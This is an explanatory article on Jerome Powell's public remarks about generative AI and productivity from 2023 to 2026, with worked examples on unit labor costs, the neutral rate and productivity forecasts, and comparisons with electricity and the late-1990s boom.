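# Jerome Powell's early remarks on generative AI and productivity, 2023–2024

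## Why a central bank cares about productivity, and where things stood in 2023

Jerome Powell chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, from February 2018 to May 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next two years, people asked Powell several times whether generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) would make workers more productive. He answered that it might, that nobody knew how much or when, and that it was too early to see an effect in the data.

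Productivity helps determine how fast an economy can grow, and how fast wages can rise, before inflation picks up. The Fed has to estimate those limits when it sets interest rates, although it does not aim to raise productivity and has few ways to do so.

### The chair, the committee and the two goals

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), led by its chair, sets the policy rate, a short-term US interest rate also called the federal funds rate. Powell (2024) described the procedure to the Economic Club of Washington, D.C., in July 2024. The committee meets eight times a year. Its nineteen participants are the seven governors in Washington, whom the US president nominates, and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. All the governors vote, along with five of the bank presidents in any given year. Powell spoke to every other participant in the ten days before a meeting and tried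 to arrive with a proposal that most of them could support.

Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. Powell called them "perfectly equal under the law" at a hearing on June 21, 2023, transcribed in the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Federal Reserve's Semi-Annual Monetary Policy Report* (2024). The Fed has had an official target of 2% annual inflation since 2012, but it has no numerical target for employment because the level an economy can sustain changes over time.

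A chair explains these decisions at a press conference on the afternoon each FOMC meeting ends. The law also requires the chair to appear before Congress four times a year, split between a House and a Senate committee, and the chair takes part in public conversations with journalists, college presidents and business clubs. The chair may open with a prepared statement, but most of the time goes to unscripted answers, and at the House hearing each member had five minutes. What Powell said about a subject therefore depended a good deal on whether anyone asked about it.

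### How productivity reaches interest rates

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It bears on the Fed's decisions through three other quantities.

Potential output is the most an economy can produce for long without pushing inflation up. It roughly equals the hours people are available to work multiplied by their output per hour, so its growth rate is about the sum of the growth rates of those two. Suppose available hours grow 0.5% a year. Potential output then grows about 2% a year if productivity grows 1.5%, and about 3.5% if productivity grows 3%. If total spending, adjusted for inflation, grows 3% a year, it will eventually push inflation up in the first case but not in the second.

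Unit labor cost is the wages employers pay per unit of output. Its growth rate is roughly wage growth minus productivity growth. In a hypothetical example, a worker earns $30 an hour and makes ten units an hour, so the labor cost is $3.00 per unit. The next year, the worker's wage rises 4%, to $31.20.

- If productivity grows 1.5%, the worker makes 10.15 units an hour. Labor cost per unit comes to about $3.07, a rise of about 2.5%.
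- If productivity grows 3%, the worker makes 10.3 units an hour. Labor cost per unit comes to about $3.03, a rise of about 1%.

A raise that is slightly too large for a 2% inflation goal when productivity grows 1.5% can fit comfortably within it when productivity grows 3%. If unit labor costs grow 2%, there is room for raises of about 3.5% in the first case and about 5% in the second. Prices don't track unit labor costs exactly, since firms have other costs and can widen or narrow their profit margins. But over several years the link is close enough that a central bank worried about wages will want to know about productivity too.

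The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Economists can't observe it, so they estimate it. A policy rate above neutral is restrictive, meaning it slows spending and, with a delay, inflation. Faster productivity growth tends to push the neutral rate up, because firms borrow more when investment pays better and households save less when they expect higher incomes. Powell (2024) described the reverse effect in *Remarks from Chair Jerome H. Powell*, a conversation at the San Francisco Fed on March 29. He listed low productivity and an aging population that saves more among the slow-moving forces behind a 40-year fall in interest rates.

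Higher productivity is therefore a reason for a lower policy rate, because it holds down labor costs, but also for a higher one, because it raises the neutral rate.

### The surprise of 2023

By June 2023 the FOMC had raised the policy rate by five percentage points in little more than a year, to a range of 5% to 5.25%. Consumer prices had risen 4.4% over the twelve months to April, on the measure the Fed uses for its inflation goal. Powell told the House Committee on Financial Services that reducing inflation would probably take "a period of below-trend growth and some softening in labor market conditions."

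The expected slow growth did not happen. The economy grew more than 3% in 2023 and unemployment stayed below 4%, yet by February 2024 inflation on the same measure had fallen to 2.5%. Powell later said that a forecast of this combination had been unheard of before the year began.

Axios' *One major reason the Fed is hesitant to cut rates*, published on February 1, 2024, reported that labor productivity had risen at an annual rate of 3.2% in the fourth quarter of 2023, the third quarterly reading in a row above 3%. These were early estimates, which the Labor Department revises as fuller data on output and hours come in, so the 3.2% is best read as what people believed at the time. Quarterly productivity figures are also volatile, so three good ones are suggestive but fall well short of a trend.

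Powell attributed the good year mainly to the recovery of the economy's supply side from the pandemic. Supply chains had collapsed under heavy demand and COVID-19 closures, and several million people had left the labor force. Fed officials had expected both problems to clear up quickly, but they persisted through 2021 and 2022. Powell recalled in San Francisco that he and his colleagues had begun to think the problems might never go away. In 2023, parts and materials flowed again and workers came back.

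He had begun to see this by June. He told the House Committee on Financial Services that, "a little bit to our surprise," more people were joining the labor force and immigration had returned to roughly its earlier trend. Job openings had fallen from about two for every unemployed person to 1.6 or 1.7, with no rise in unemployment. Employers were finding it easier to hire, and fewer workers were quitting.

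This explanation accounts for growth and inflation better than it accounts for productivity. More workers mean more hours, which raises potential output but not necessarily output per hour. Supply chains affect productivity more directly. A car plant that is short of chips pays workers who cannot finish cars, and when the chips arrive, the same hours produce more. Lower turnover probably helped too, since new hires take time to learn a job. Both gains happen only once, so when the plant is running normally again, output per hour goes back to its usual rate of growth.

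Powell expected that to happen. "My guess is that we may shake out and be back where we were," he said of productivity at his press conference on January 31, 2024, as Axios reported. With the numbers from the example above, if productivity growth fell from 3% back to 1.5% while wages kept rising 4%, growth in unit labor costs would rise from about 1% to about 2.5%, and some of the help with inflation would disappear.

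Private economists also saw both possibilities. Joe Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM thought a lasting boom could be "a potential game-changer for the American economy." Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America warned that the economy risked overheating if the boom faded. The 2023 data could not show which was happening, because a one-time recovery and the start of a lasting improvement would have looked much alike. The timing of the supply recovery supported Powell's explanation, but the upswing had already lasted longer than some Fed officials expected, which counted against it. He did not count generative AI among the causes, and at the same press conference he said any gains from it would come in the longer run, if at all.

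### AI in Powell's public remarks

Little is on record from Powell himself about generative AI in 2023. Three occasions that year would have suited the subject, but the accounts of them contain no remark by him about it.

Neither Powell nor any member mentioned AI at the House hearing on June 21. Over about three hours, members asked him about interest rates, bank capital, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, housing, digital currencies, climate change and a rock concert he had attended. He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee the next day. *The Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2023), a summary of that hearing by the securities industry association SIFMA, lists no question about AI, though it may have left out a passing remark.

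The third occasion was a December 1 visit to Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta. Powell and Lisa Cook, a Fed governor and Spelman graduate, joined a roundtable on technology and entrepreneurship with professors, founders and investors. According to Spelman College's *Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell Addresses State of the Economy* (2023), Cook asked what AI might do to the workforce. The panelists replied that AI needed guardrails and regulation and that schools should teach students to understand it. Powell closed the session by praising Atlanta's science and engineering schools. "People need skills, they need role models, they need education," he said. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Fed Chair Powell hears struggles of Black founders at Spelman visit* (2023) focuses on Black founders' difficulty raising money and reports no remarks by Powell on AI.

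Powell spoke in public many other times that year, including after every FOMC meeting, so he may have mentioned the subject then. But these occasions give little basis for attributing any particular view of generative AI to him before January 2024.

Cook (2023) gave the Fed's fuller early treatment of the subject in *Generative AI, Productivity, the Labor Market, and Choice Behavior*, a speech to economists in Toronto on September 22. She began with why productivity matters to the Fed's two goals, stable prices and maximum employment. Technologies that make workers more productive allow "greater wage growth consistent with stable prices," she said, and the adjustment that follows can affect maximum employment.

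Cook then asked whether generative AI was a general purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such technologies spread across the economy, keep improving for a long time and make research more productive. She found generative AI promising on all three counts. Nearly every job involves communication, which AI makes more efficient. Early studies had also found gains in coding and customer service, although she called the evidence patchy. Progress had been explosive, but she left open whether it would last. In research, AI could suggest hypotheses that scientists might not have thought of.

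She did not commit to a timeline. She noted that factories began using the electric dynamo in the 1890s, but it did not lift manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. New inventions now spread faster, and AI was arriving in an economy already full of computers. Still, she argued, the full benefit would not come until firms had retrained workers and changed how they were organized and managed. She was cautiously optimistic about jobs but expected a difficult transition for some workers.

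These were Cook's opinions, not Powell's. She said in the speech that she was not speaking for the Fed's board or the FOMC. When Powell was asked at the June hearing about a colleague's speech on climate risk, he had said that governors and Reserve Bank presidents have always been free to hold their own views.

Powell said little about AI in public even after he began answering questions about it. The San Francisco conversation in March 2024 lasted about 45 minutes and came to productivity more than once, but AI does not appear in the full transcript. Powell said that the country's long-run prosperity depends far more on people's skills and "the evolution of technology" than on anything the Fed does. He also described how closely European finance ministers were studying their own countries' weak productivity growth.

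At the Economic Club of Washington on July 15, 2024, the moderator, David Rubenstein, asked Powell whether the Fed had thought of giving ChatGPT all its data and asking what to do. "We haven't done that," Powell said. He said the Fed had tried "little things," such as having ChatGPT draft questions for his press conference, and that real journalists' questions were better.

The Fed took the technology more seriously than the joke suggests. Two weeks earlier, Powell had told a European Central Bank forum that the Fed was investigating how generative AI might affect productivity, inflation and the labor market, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Investigating AI's Potential Impact on Jobs, Economy*.

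## Why Powell expected any gains to be uncertain and late

Powell gave his views on AI and productivity mostly at four public events in 2024: a press conference in January, a House hearing in March, and conversations at Stanford in April and in Dallas in November. His answers became more optimistic over the year, but he never claimed that AI had already raised productivity or gave a date when it would.

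### The 2024 answers

On January 31, Powell raised the question of whether the economy would come out of the pandemic more productive "on a sustained basis" and said, "I don't know." He guessed that productivity growth would return to its old pace. According to Axios, he said generative AI might raise productivity, "but probably not in the short run." He said "probably, maybe" about a gain in the longer run.

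Powell appeared before the House Committee on Financial Services again on March 6. In the financial newswire investingLive's summary of his answer on AI, the effect on productivity was hard to predict, he was not sure whether AI would augment or replace labor, and there was hope that the current productivity gains would last. These are paraphrases, so they are better evidence of what he covered than of how strongly he put it. If the hope was his own, he had softened a little since January.

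In *Opening Remarks* (2024), Powell told a Stanford audience on April 3 that he would discuss the economy, monetary policy and the Fed's independence, so AI probably came up in the questions afterwards. An investment blog post, *Powell’s speech yesterday*, quotes him as saying that AI should increase productivity and that "everyone sees that," but that it was "too soon for AI, I think, to be affecting the productivity numbers." Benzinga's *Fed Chair Powell Says AI Should Increase Productivity* (2024), a newswire item from the same day, supports the first half of the quotation. The second half rests on the blog, though it fits what he said elsewhere that year.

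Powell gave his fullest answer in Dallas on November 14, to Catherine Rampell, a Washington Post columnist. The local chamber of commerce published George's (2024) account of the event, *DRC hosts Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell to discuss economic forecast*. Powell said that credible organizations expected "a large burst in productivity in the next decade" and that "very credible skeptics" thought such claims were overdone. Historically, he said, new technology does not show up in the productivity statistics at first, "and then it shows up a lot but much later." He said the effect is "usually later and bigger than we expect," and that this might be true of AI as well.

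Powell's example of slow adoption was the banks that the Fed supervises. He told Rampell that they were "not really using it yet" and knew the risks. ABA Banking Journal's *Powell: FOMC in no hurry to lower rates* (2024) quotes him saying that regulated banks "are not just loosing it on their customers." Banks are the firms a Fed chair knows best, but they are a poor guide to the whole economy because regulation gives them more reason for caution than a software firm has. When Powell discussed why productivity had been growing, he pointed to new businesses and people changing jobs, according to investingLive.

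Lisa Cook, the Fed governor who had given the 2023 speech on generative AI, read the data much as Powell did. In October 2024, the trade publication CFO Dive reported her saying that AI had yet to show signs of lifting productivity. She added that the modest growth of recent years already included gains from some older types of AI. She considered it an open question whether generative AI would add a similar amount or more.

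### Whether, how much, how soon, and for whom

Powell's short answers combined several claims, and evidence for one of them is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Powell became more confident that gains would come. In January he said AI would "maybe" raise productivity, and by April he said it "should." He said little about the size of the gains until he spoke in Dallas, where he said forecasters disagreed and then leaned toward the optimists with his remark about history. His view of when the gains would arrive barely changed all year.

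The absence of AI from the 2024 data supports only the claim about timing. One would expect it whether large gains were ten years away or the gains were never going to amount to much.

Whether AI helps workers or displaces them can't be determined from productivity figures. Suppose ten accountants prepare 1,000 tax returns a year, and AI lets each of them work twice as fast. The firm still needs all ten if clients bring in another 1,000 returns, but only five if no new clients come. Output per hour doubles in both cases. In March Powell left open whether AI would help workers or displace them. In Dallas he said it was obvious that AI could replace a lot of human work, including the work of "well-educated humans," but he didn't say how many jobs employers would cut.

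The setting probably explains some of the warmer tone in Dallas. In January he was explaining a year of unexpected productivity growth, and AI was one of several possible reasons it might continue. In Dallas he was talking about AI itself and had time to describe it as "an extraordinary set of developments."

### How a technology reaches the statistics

Electricity is the standard example of the delay Powell described. As Cook had noted, it did not raise manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

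Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but factories were slow to adopt electric power. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

Reorganization took longer still. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove the machines through belts. The machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but had few other benefits. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order the work required, in a light single-story building, and switch off the idle ones. But this often meant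 building a new factory, and owners had little reason to hurry while their old ones still worked.

National statistics add a further delay because they average over every firm. If firms that produce a tenth of the country's output become 10% more productive, national productivity rises by only about 1%.

The statistics can also understate the early gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To use a new technology well, a firm has to retrain people and redesign how they work. This is an investment, since the benefits come later, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output, even though they count the hours spent on it.

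Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. One year, ten of them redesign the production process instead of making goods.

- The firm sells $9 million of goods for the same hours, so measured productivity falls 10%. If the new process is worth the $1 million of goods those ten people would have made, true productivity has not changed.
- The next year all 100 go back to making goods and produce $11 million. Measured productivity jumps 22%, from $9 million to $11 million, while the true improvement is 10%.

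On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, roughly in a J shape. The gains from computers may have followed this pattern. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s.

Generative AI has moved through the first two steps much faster than electricity did. In his speech *AI and the Economy*, Fed Vice Chair Jefferson (2025) cited a survey in which the share of workers using it rose from 30.1% in December 2024 to 45.9% by the middle of 2025. His *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability* cited another survey, in which the share of adults aged 18 to 64 using it for work rose more slowly, from 33% in August 2024 to 37% a year later. The surveys probably differ in whom they asked and what they counted as use, but both show quick adoption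 for a product that was less than three years old.

Firms have been slower than their employees to adopt AI. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* reports that about 17% of US firms used AI in December 2025, and that some workers use it without telling their managers. Most of those firms were still experimenting or running pilots, and some had abandoned their trials. According to the article, full gains will require retraining, new management practices and costly experiments. Cook made a similar point in 2023.

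The delay may well be shorter this time, because AI runs on computers that offices already own and firms don't need new buildings to use it. It is harder to predict how quickly firms will reorganize around it.

Powell's rule of "later and bigger" also has a weakness as a forecast. People remember electricity and computers because they eventually raised productivity. Many other inventions never showed up in the statistics, and nobody cites them as precedents. The successful technologies are a good reason not to dismiss AI because its early numbers are flat, but they are much weaker evidence that the eventual gain will be large.

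### How far apart the forecasters were

Powell named no forecasters in Dallas. The two forecasts below illustrate the range he described, and he may have had others in mind.

The high forecast came from Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani in March 2023. They went through a government database of the tasks that make up each occupation and judged which ones generative AI could do. They estimated that about two-thirds of US jobs were exposed to some degree, and that in most of those AI could take over between a quarter and a half of the work. They assumed that most of the affected workers would keep their jobs and put the freed time to productive use, and that about 7% of workers would lose their jobs to AI, with most eventually finding others. On these assumptions, AI would raise US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, or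 about 15% in total. But the ten years start only once adoption is widespread, so the forecast is compatible with Powell's view that gains would come late.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT reached a far lower number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He shared the Nobel prize in economics a month before Powell spoke in Dallas, so he certainly qualifies as a credible skeptic. His calculation multiplies three numbers:

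- AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, weighted by their economic value.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- On those tasks AI would cut total costs by about 14%. Experiments had found savings of about 27% in labor costs, and labor is a little over half of total costs.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. Acemoglu measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital together, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Goldman's. Labor productivity would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest in equipment, but that closes only a small part of the gap between the two estimates.

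Most of the disagreement is about the second number. Briggs and Kodnani asked what AI could do once its use was widespread, while Acemoglu asked what firms would find worth paying for within ten years. He also took his cost savings from early experiments and assumed that AI would mainly make existing tasks cheaper. If the systems get much better, or if they speed up research and lead to new products, his estimate will be too low. Goldman's estimate will be too high if firms don't turn the saved time into more output.

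The gap between the two estimates is very large for a central bank. An extra 1.5 points a year would double the 1.5% productivity growth used in the earlier examples, while Acemoglu's figure would be too small to show after rounding. Given the evidence in 2024, Powell was reasonable to refuse to choose between them.

### Productivity since 2024

Powell's January 2024 guess that productivity growth would fall back to its old pace turned out to be wrong, as he later acknowledged. At his March 18, 2026, press conference, reporter Archie Hall noted that FOMC participants had raised their estimate of the economy's long-run growth from 1.8% to 2% and asked whether AI was the reason. "I think it's just productivity," Powell replied, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference* (2026). He added, "I never thought I'd see this many years of really high productivity,"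 and said he now expected it to continue.

Powell said productivity had picked up four or five years earlier, "and that's not because of generative AI." A possible cause was what firms had done to get by with fewer people during the pandemic labor shortage. He thought generative AI should certainly contribute, but said "we haven't really started to see the effects."

The productivity upswing began four or five years before March 2026, in 2021 or early 2022. That was before ChatGPT existed, which supports Powell's account of how the upswing started. The timing is weaker evidence of what has kept it going, and in the same answer Powell said that nobody would know the real cause for years. He also said that forecasters distrust periods of high productivity because they are rare and often disappear when the data are revised.

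According to a table of Fed officials' remarks by the consulting firm Yardeni Research (2026), however, Powell credited "AI and automation" with contributing to productivity growth. The table attributes this to his press conference on December 10, 2025, but it paraphrases him in one line, and "automation" could cover much more than generative AI. The March transcript deserves more weight because it has his own words.

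Other Fed officials have not found a clear effect either. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a 2026 speech, the president of the St. Louis Fed attributed the recovery in productivity largely to firms' investment in automation technologies, including AI, but called AI's own effect on national productivity "less clear," both now and in the future. Cook said in February 2026 that the effect might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide statistics, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*.

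Rough arithmetic suggests why AI's effect on productivity is so hard to see in the data. If 37% of workers use AI, each saves 4% of their hours, and all of them fill the saved time with equally useful work, output per hour rises about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is a lot for an economy whose productivity might otherwise grow 1.5% a year. But it is well within the usual swings and revisions of the quarterly figures, so an effect of this size could already be in the data undetected.

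Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chair in May 2026, has been more willing to see an early effect. He told the House Financial Services Committee on July 14 that AI seemed to have made workers "a bit more productive" in recent months, according to FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI ‘hasn’t displaced workers’ so far, has boosted productivity* (2026). He said it was too early to tell whether this would last. Much like Powell, he expected a material improvement over the long term, but cautioned that "the long term can be quite far out."

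Warsh differs more on how large the gains could be. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that he told a Fed conference in San Francisco on November 16 that AI might "supercharge idea generation." If it did, growth could stay well above its long-run average. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out this possibility, which could also make the history of electricity a poor guide. Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, reports that technology executives at the same conference described major productivity gains. Their accounts are compatible with the officials' caution, since large gains at some firms can take years to raise the national average.

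### Replacing workers or helping them

Powell became more worried about jobs after 2024. On June 24, 2025, Representative Bill Foster asked him about technology executives who were predicting job losses within a few years. Powell answered that people who had seen AI at work had to be "kind of stunned" by its abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence may replace jobs soon, Fed Chairman Jerome Powell warns*. He thought AI might "replace a lot of jobs" at first, rather than just help people do them, but might raise both productivity and employment in the long run. Foster asked whether the Fed had a plan for such a disruption, and Powell said that was a task for Congress.

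This answer was more definite than the one he had given in March 2024, because he now put the two possibilities in order, saying that replacement might come first and broader gains later. His colleague Christopher Waller was less concerned. In an October 2025 speech summarized by Yardeni Research, Waller argued that machines and workers complement each other, since the US capital stock had grown sevenfold since 1950 while unemployment was about where it had started. Although that is reassuring about the long run, a comparison over 75 years is little guide to the first few years, which were what worried Powell.

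The evidence so far is mixed. Cook noted in February 2026 that unemployment among recent college graduates had risen over the last few years, while some employers were giving AI the tasks that entry-level workers used to do. The timing suggests a link, but weak hiring for other reasons would also hit new graduates first. Overall unemployment was still 4.3%, and layoffs were low. *Jerome Powell to Gen Z* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in March Powell told Harvard students to learn to use AI rather than worry about it.

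In July, Warsh told the House committee that AI "hasn't displaced workers at this point." He was less sure about the next year or two, when he thought AI might add to the workforce or temporarily disrupt it. By November he was listing widespread job loss among the risks.

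## Why he thought AI mattered little for interest rates at the time

At Stanford on April 3, 2024, Powell said AI was not yet affecting productivity and set aside the question of what it might do to interest rates. He said that where the neutral rate would settle "doesn't really matter for policy today." Bloomberg's *Summers Says Hot Jobs Data Show Neutral Fed Rate ‘Much Higher’* (2024) also quotes this phrase, and the blog post *Powell’s speech yesterday* has a longer version. Powell explained that the question was really about a time after the pandemic, when the country would be "well into the AI investment boom and the effects of AI." He thought the answer mattered little for getting inflation down to 2% while keeping growth and the labor market strong.

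Powell was talking about the decisions immediately ahead, and he did not say that AI would have no effect on interest rates. He mentioned neither AI nor the neutral rate in his prepared text that day. He said the FOMC had held its policy rate steady since the previous July and that most participants expected to start lowering it sometime in 2024; the decision at hand was when to begin.

### How AI could push rates up or down

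AI can raise the neutral rate before it makes anyone more productive. A company that builds a data center hires electricians, buys chips and transformers, and often borrows to pay for them. It competes with home builders and manufacturers for the same workers and savings. If the economy is already producing all it can, interest rates have to rise to get others to spend less. This happens even if the data center turns out to be a bad investment.

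Expectations that AI will speed up growth also push interest rates up, because they lead firms to borrow more and households to save less. This happens even if the expectations turn out to be wrong.

Higher productivity, once it arrives, can also hold inflation down by slowing the growth of unit labor costs. That lets a central bank cut its policy rate, at least until spending catches up with the economy's greater capacity.

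The investment probably comes before the cheaper output, perhaps long before if Powell was right about slow adoption.

### The arithmetic in April 2024

Interest rates affect spending mainly through the real rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. With a policy rate of 5.3% and expected inflation of 2.5%, the real rate was 2.8%. If the real neutral rate was 0.5%, policy was restrictive by 2.3 percentage points. It would still have been restrictive by 1.3 points if AI or anything else had raised the real neutral rate to 1.5%.

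A policy rate of 5.3% would have kept slowing the economy unless the real neutral rate rose to 2.8%. Fed officials' median estimate of the neutral rate in March 2024 was about 2.6%, or 0.6% in real terms if inflation is at its 2% goal. Even if the extra 1.5 points of annual productivity growth that Goldman Sachs forecast had raised the neutral rate one for one, the real neutral rate would have been only about 2.1%.

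So Powell could be confident that policy was restrictive without knowing what AI would do, but much less sure how restrictive it was, since the restraint in the second case is little more than half that in the first.

### Summers's objection

Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary, argued throughout that spring that the Fed had the neutral rate wrong. In March 2024 Powell told the Senate Banking Committee that interest rates were "well above neutral." Summers responded the next day that it was a mistake to call policy substantially restrictive, Bloomberg reported. On April 5 he put the neutral rate at 4% or higher and said policy was only slightly restrictive. Subtracting 2% inflation gives a real neutral rate of at least 2%, so policy in the example is restrictive by at most 0.8 percentage points.

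His evidence was the strength of the economy. Employers had added 303,000 jobs in March, more than any forecaster in Bloomberg's survey had predicted, and unemployment had fallen to 3.8%. Stock and credit markets had also made money easier to raise. In *Is US Monetary Policy Restrictive?*, a set of slides for the Hoover Institution, Summers (2024) offered two explanations: the neutral rate had risen, or spending had become less sensitive to interest rates. Many homeowners, for example, had locked in cheap mortgages before rates went up. He did not base his argument on AI in either place, but an AI investment boom would strengthen the first explanation.

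If Summers was right, policy was doing less to bring inflation down than the Fed believed, and there would be fewer rate cuts to come. Getting from 5.3% to a neutral rate of 2.6% takes about eleven quarter-point cuts, while getting to 4% takes about five. Summers opposed a cut in June and thought there was a real possibility that the next move should be an increase.

Summers compared ignoring the neutral rate to driving without looking at the speedometer, though he said he had not seen Powell's exact remarks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because economists can't read the neutral rate off a gauge. They can only infer it from how spending and inflation respond to the policy rate, and Powell was already watching that response. Summers was more convincing when he said that nobody can judge policy without some idea of the neutral rate. Powell's statement to the Senate was itself a claim about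 that rate, but it required only a ceiling, which is much easier to defend than a precise estimate.

### Powell's reply: policy was working

Powell told the Stanford audience that monetary policy was "working broadly as expected" and that it was too soon to conclude the link between interest rates and the economy had broken. In his prepared text, he said tight policy was holding back demand, particularly for things people buy on credit. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had fallen from 4.8% to 2.8% in a year.

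Powell attributed the strong growth Summers cited largely to the recovery of supply after the pandemic. He had said in San Francisco five days earlier that this recovery "makes its own growth."

That explanation also weakens Powell's evidence. If better supply brought inflation down, it is hard to tell from the fall in inflation how much high interest rates contributed. Powell conceded in San Francisco that the economy as a whole did not seem to be suffering from the level of rates, but he said rates were affecting the parts most sensitive to borrowing costs. Those effects were better evidence for his view than the inflation figures.

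The next few months mostly supported his view. By mid-July he could report that growth had slowed to about 1.5% in the first half of the year and that the labor market was no tighter than before the pandemic. In August, Summers said the Fed had in the end done enough to right the economy (Anstey, 2024, *‘I’ve got to give the Fed credit,’ Larry Summers says*). Summers was judging the fight against inflation as a whole, and his comment did not settle where the neutral rate was.

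### Why the estimate mattered more as rates fell

By then, Powell had moved somewhat toward Summers's view. On July 15, with the policy rate still at about 5.3%, he told the Economic Club of Washington that policy felt restrictive, but not severely so. In March he had described the same rate as "well into restrictive territory." He now inferred that the neutral rate "probably has risen" since the years between the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, though he said he could not prove it.

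Powell reasoned that if a rate this high was not severely damaging the economy, the neutral rate was probably higher than it used to be. He did not cite AI as a cause. AI came up later in the conversation, when Rubenstein asked about ChatGPT, and neither man connected it with interest rates.

In September the FOMC made its first cut, which Powell described as the start of "moving toward a more neutral stance," according to the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2024). By the time he spoke in Dallas on November 14, the policy rate was about 4.6%. In investingLive's paraphrase, he said that policy was still restrictive, though he couldn't say by how much, and that the committee might need to slow down as it approached the plausible range of neutral.

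The table below extends the earlier example to show why, with expected inflation held at 2.5%. Positive numbers mean policy is restrictive, and negative numbers mean it stimulates spending.

| Policy rate | Real rate | Real neutral rate of 0.5% | Real neutral rate of 1.5% | Real neutral rate of 2% (Summers's minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (April 2024) | 2.8% | +2.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| 4.6% (November 2024) | 2.1% | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
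| 3.6% (March 2026) | 1.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

With interest rates at 5.3%, policy is restrictive on all three estimates of the neutral rate, and Powell's argument depended on this. At 3.6%, policy is restrictive on the first estimate but stimulative on the other two, so a committee trying to reduce inflation could be adding to it without knowing. Cutting rates more slowly is sensible because it gives the economy time to react before the next cut, but it also means that the neutral rate has begun to affect decisions.

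### Greenspan and the boom of the late 1990s

The American boom of the late 1990s is the usual precedent for a technology that lets an economy grow quickly without inflation. Businesses had been buying computers for years, and the internet now connected them. Productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year over the previous two decades to more than 2.5% in the second half of the 1990s.

In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, a speech at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Powell (2018) described how the Fed set interest rates in the late 1990s. In mid-1996 unemployment was lower than most economists thought the country could sustain, and many members of the FOMC wanted to raise rates before inflation picked up. Then Fed chair Alan Greenspan had a hunch that productivity was accelerating and that the economy could grow faster than the estimates implied. He persuaded the committee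 to wait one more meeting, and then another. The committee raised the policy rate only once between mid-1996 and late 1998. Over the two years from the third quarter of 1996, core inflation fell from 1.8% to 1.3%.

Powell contrasted this with the 1960s and 1970s, when policymakers trusted an estimate of sustainable unemployment that was far too low and let inflation rise. He concluded that a central bank should not rely too heavily on quantities it cannot observe, such as the neutral rate. He took the same approach in his answer at Stanford six years later.

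However, the 2018 speech also contains support for Summers. Powell said estimates of the neutral rate had fallen by about a percentage point since the end of 2013. That meant policy had been stimulating the economy less than the Fed believed when it began raising rates, and he said such changes had "big implications." Summers was making the same argument about a rise in the neutral rate.

At the time, BloombergQuint took the speech as a sign that Powell would keep rates low to accommodate a rise in productivity. But he gave it four years before ChatGPT, and he is not known to have compared AI to the 1990s boom in 2023 or 2024, though other people did. Axios (2024) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that January that many participants hoped for something like the 1990s. It asked whether 2024 would resemble 1987, when computers had not yet raised productivity, or 1995, when they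 were about to.

The analogy works best as a description of the Fed's problem. In both periods, officials had to decide, before the data were conclusive, whether the economy's limits had changed. Both times, the chair preferred to wait for evidence.

But Greenspan had held off on raising rates while inflation was below 2% and falling, whereas Powell in 2024 was holding off on cutting them while inflation was above 2%, after the worst surge in 40 years. Powell also had much less evidence of a technological gain, since he did not think AI had shown up in the productivity figures at all.

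The 1990s are an even weaker precedent for cutting rates in response to AI. The Fed's policy rate rose from 5.25% in mid-1996 to 5.5% two years later. After subtracting core inflation, the rate rose from about 3.5% to 4.2%, so policy tightened in real terms while Greenspan waited. The Fed cut rates in late 1998 because of financial turmoil after Russia defaulted on its debt. It then raised the rate from 4.75% in mid-1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, while the boom continued.

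Charles Schwab's *Can AI Productivity Gain Cut Inflation?* makes a similar argument, noting that the policy rate was below 4% in late 1993 and higher by mid-2000. That comparison overstates the case, because much of the increase came in 1994 and early 1995, before productivity growth picked up.

### Data centers and the 2026 debate

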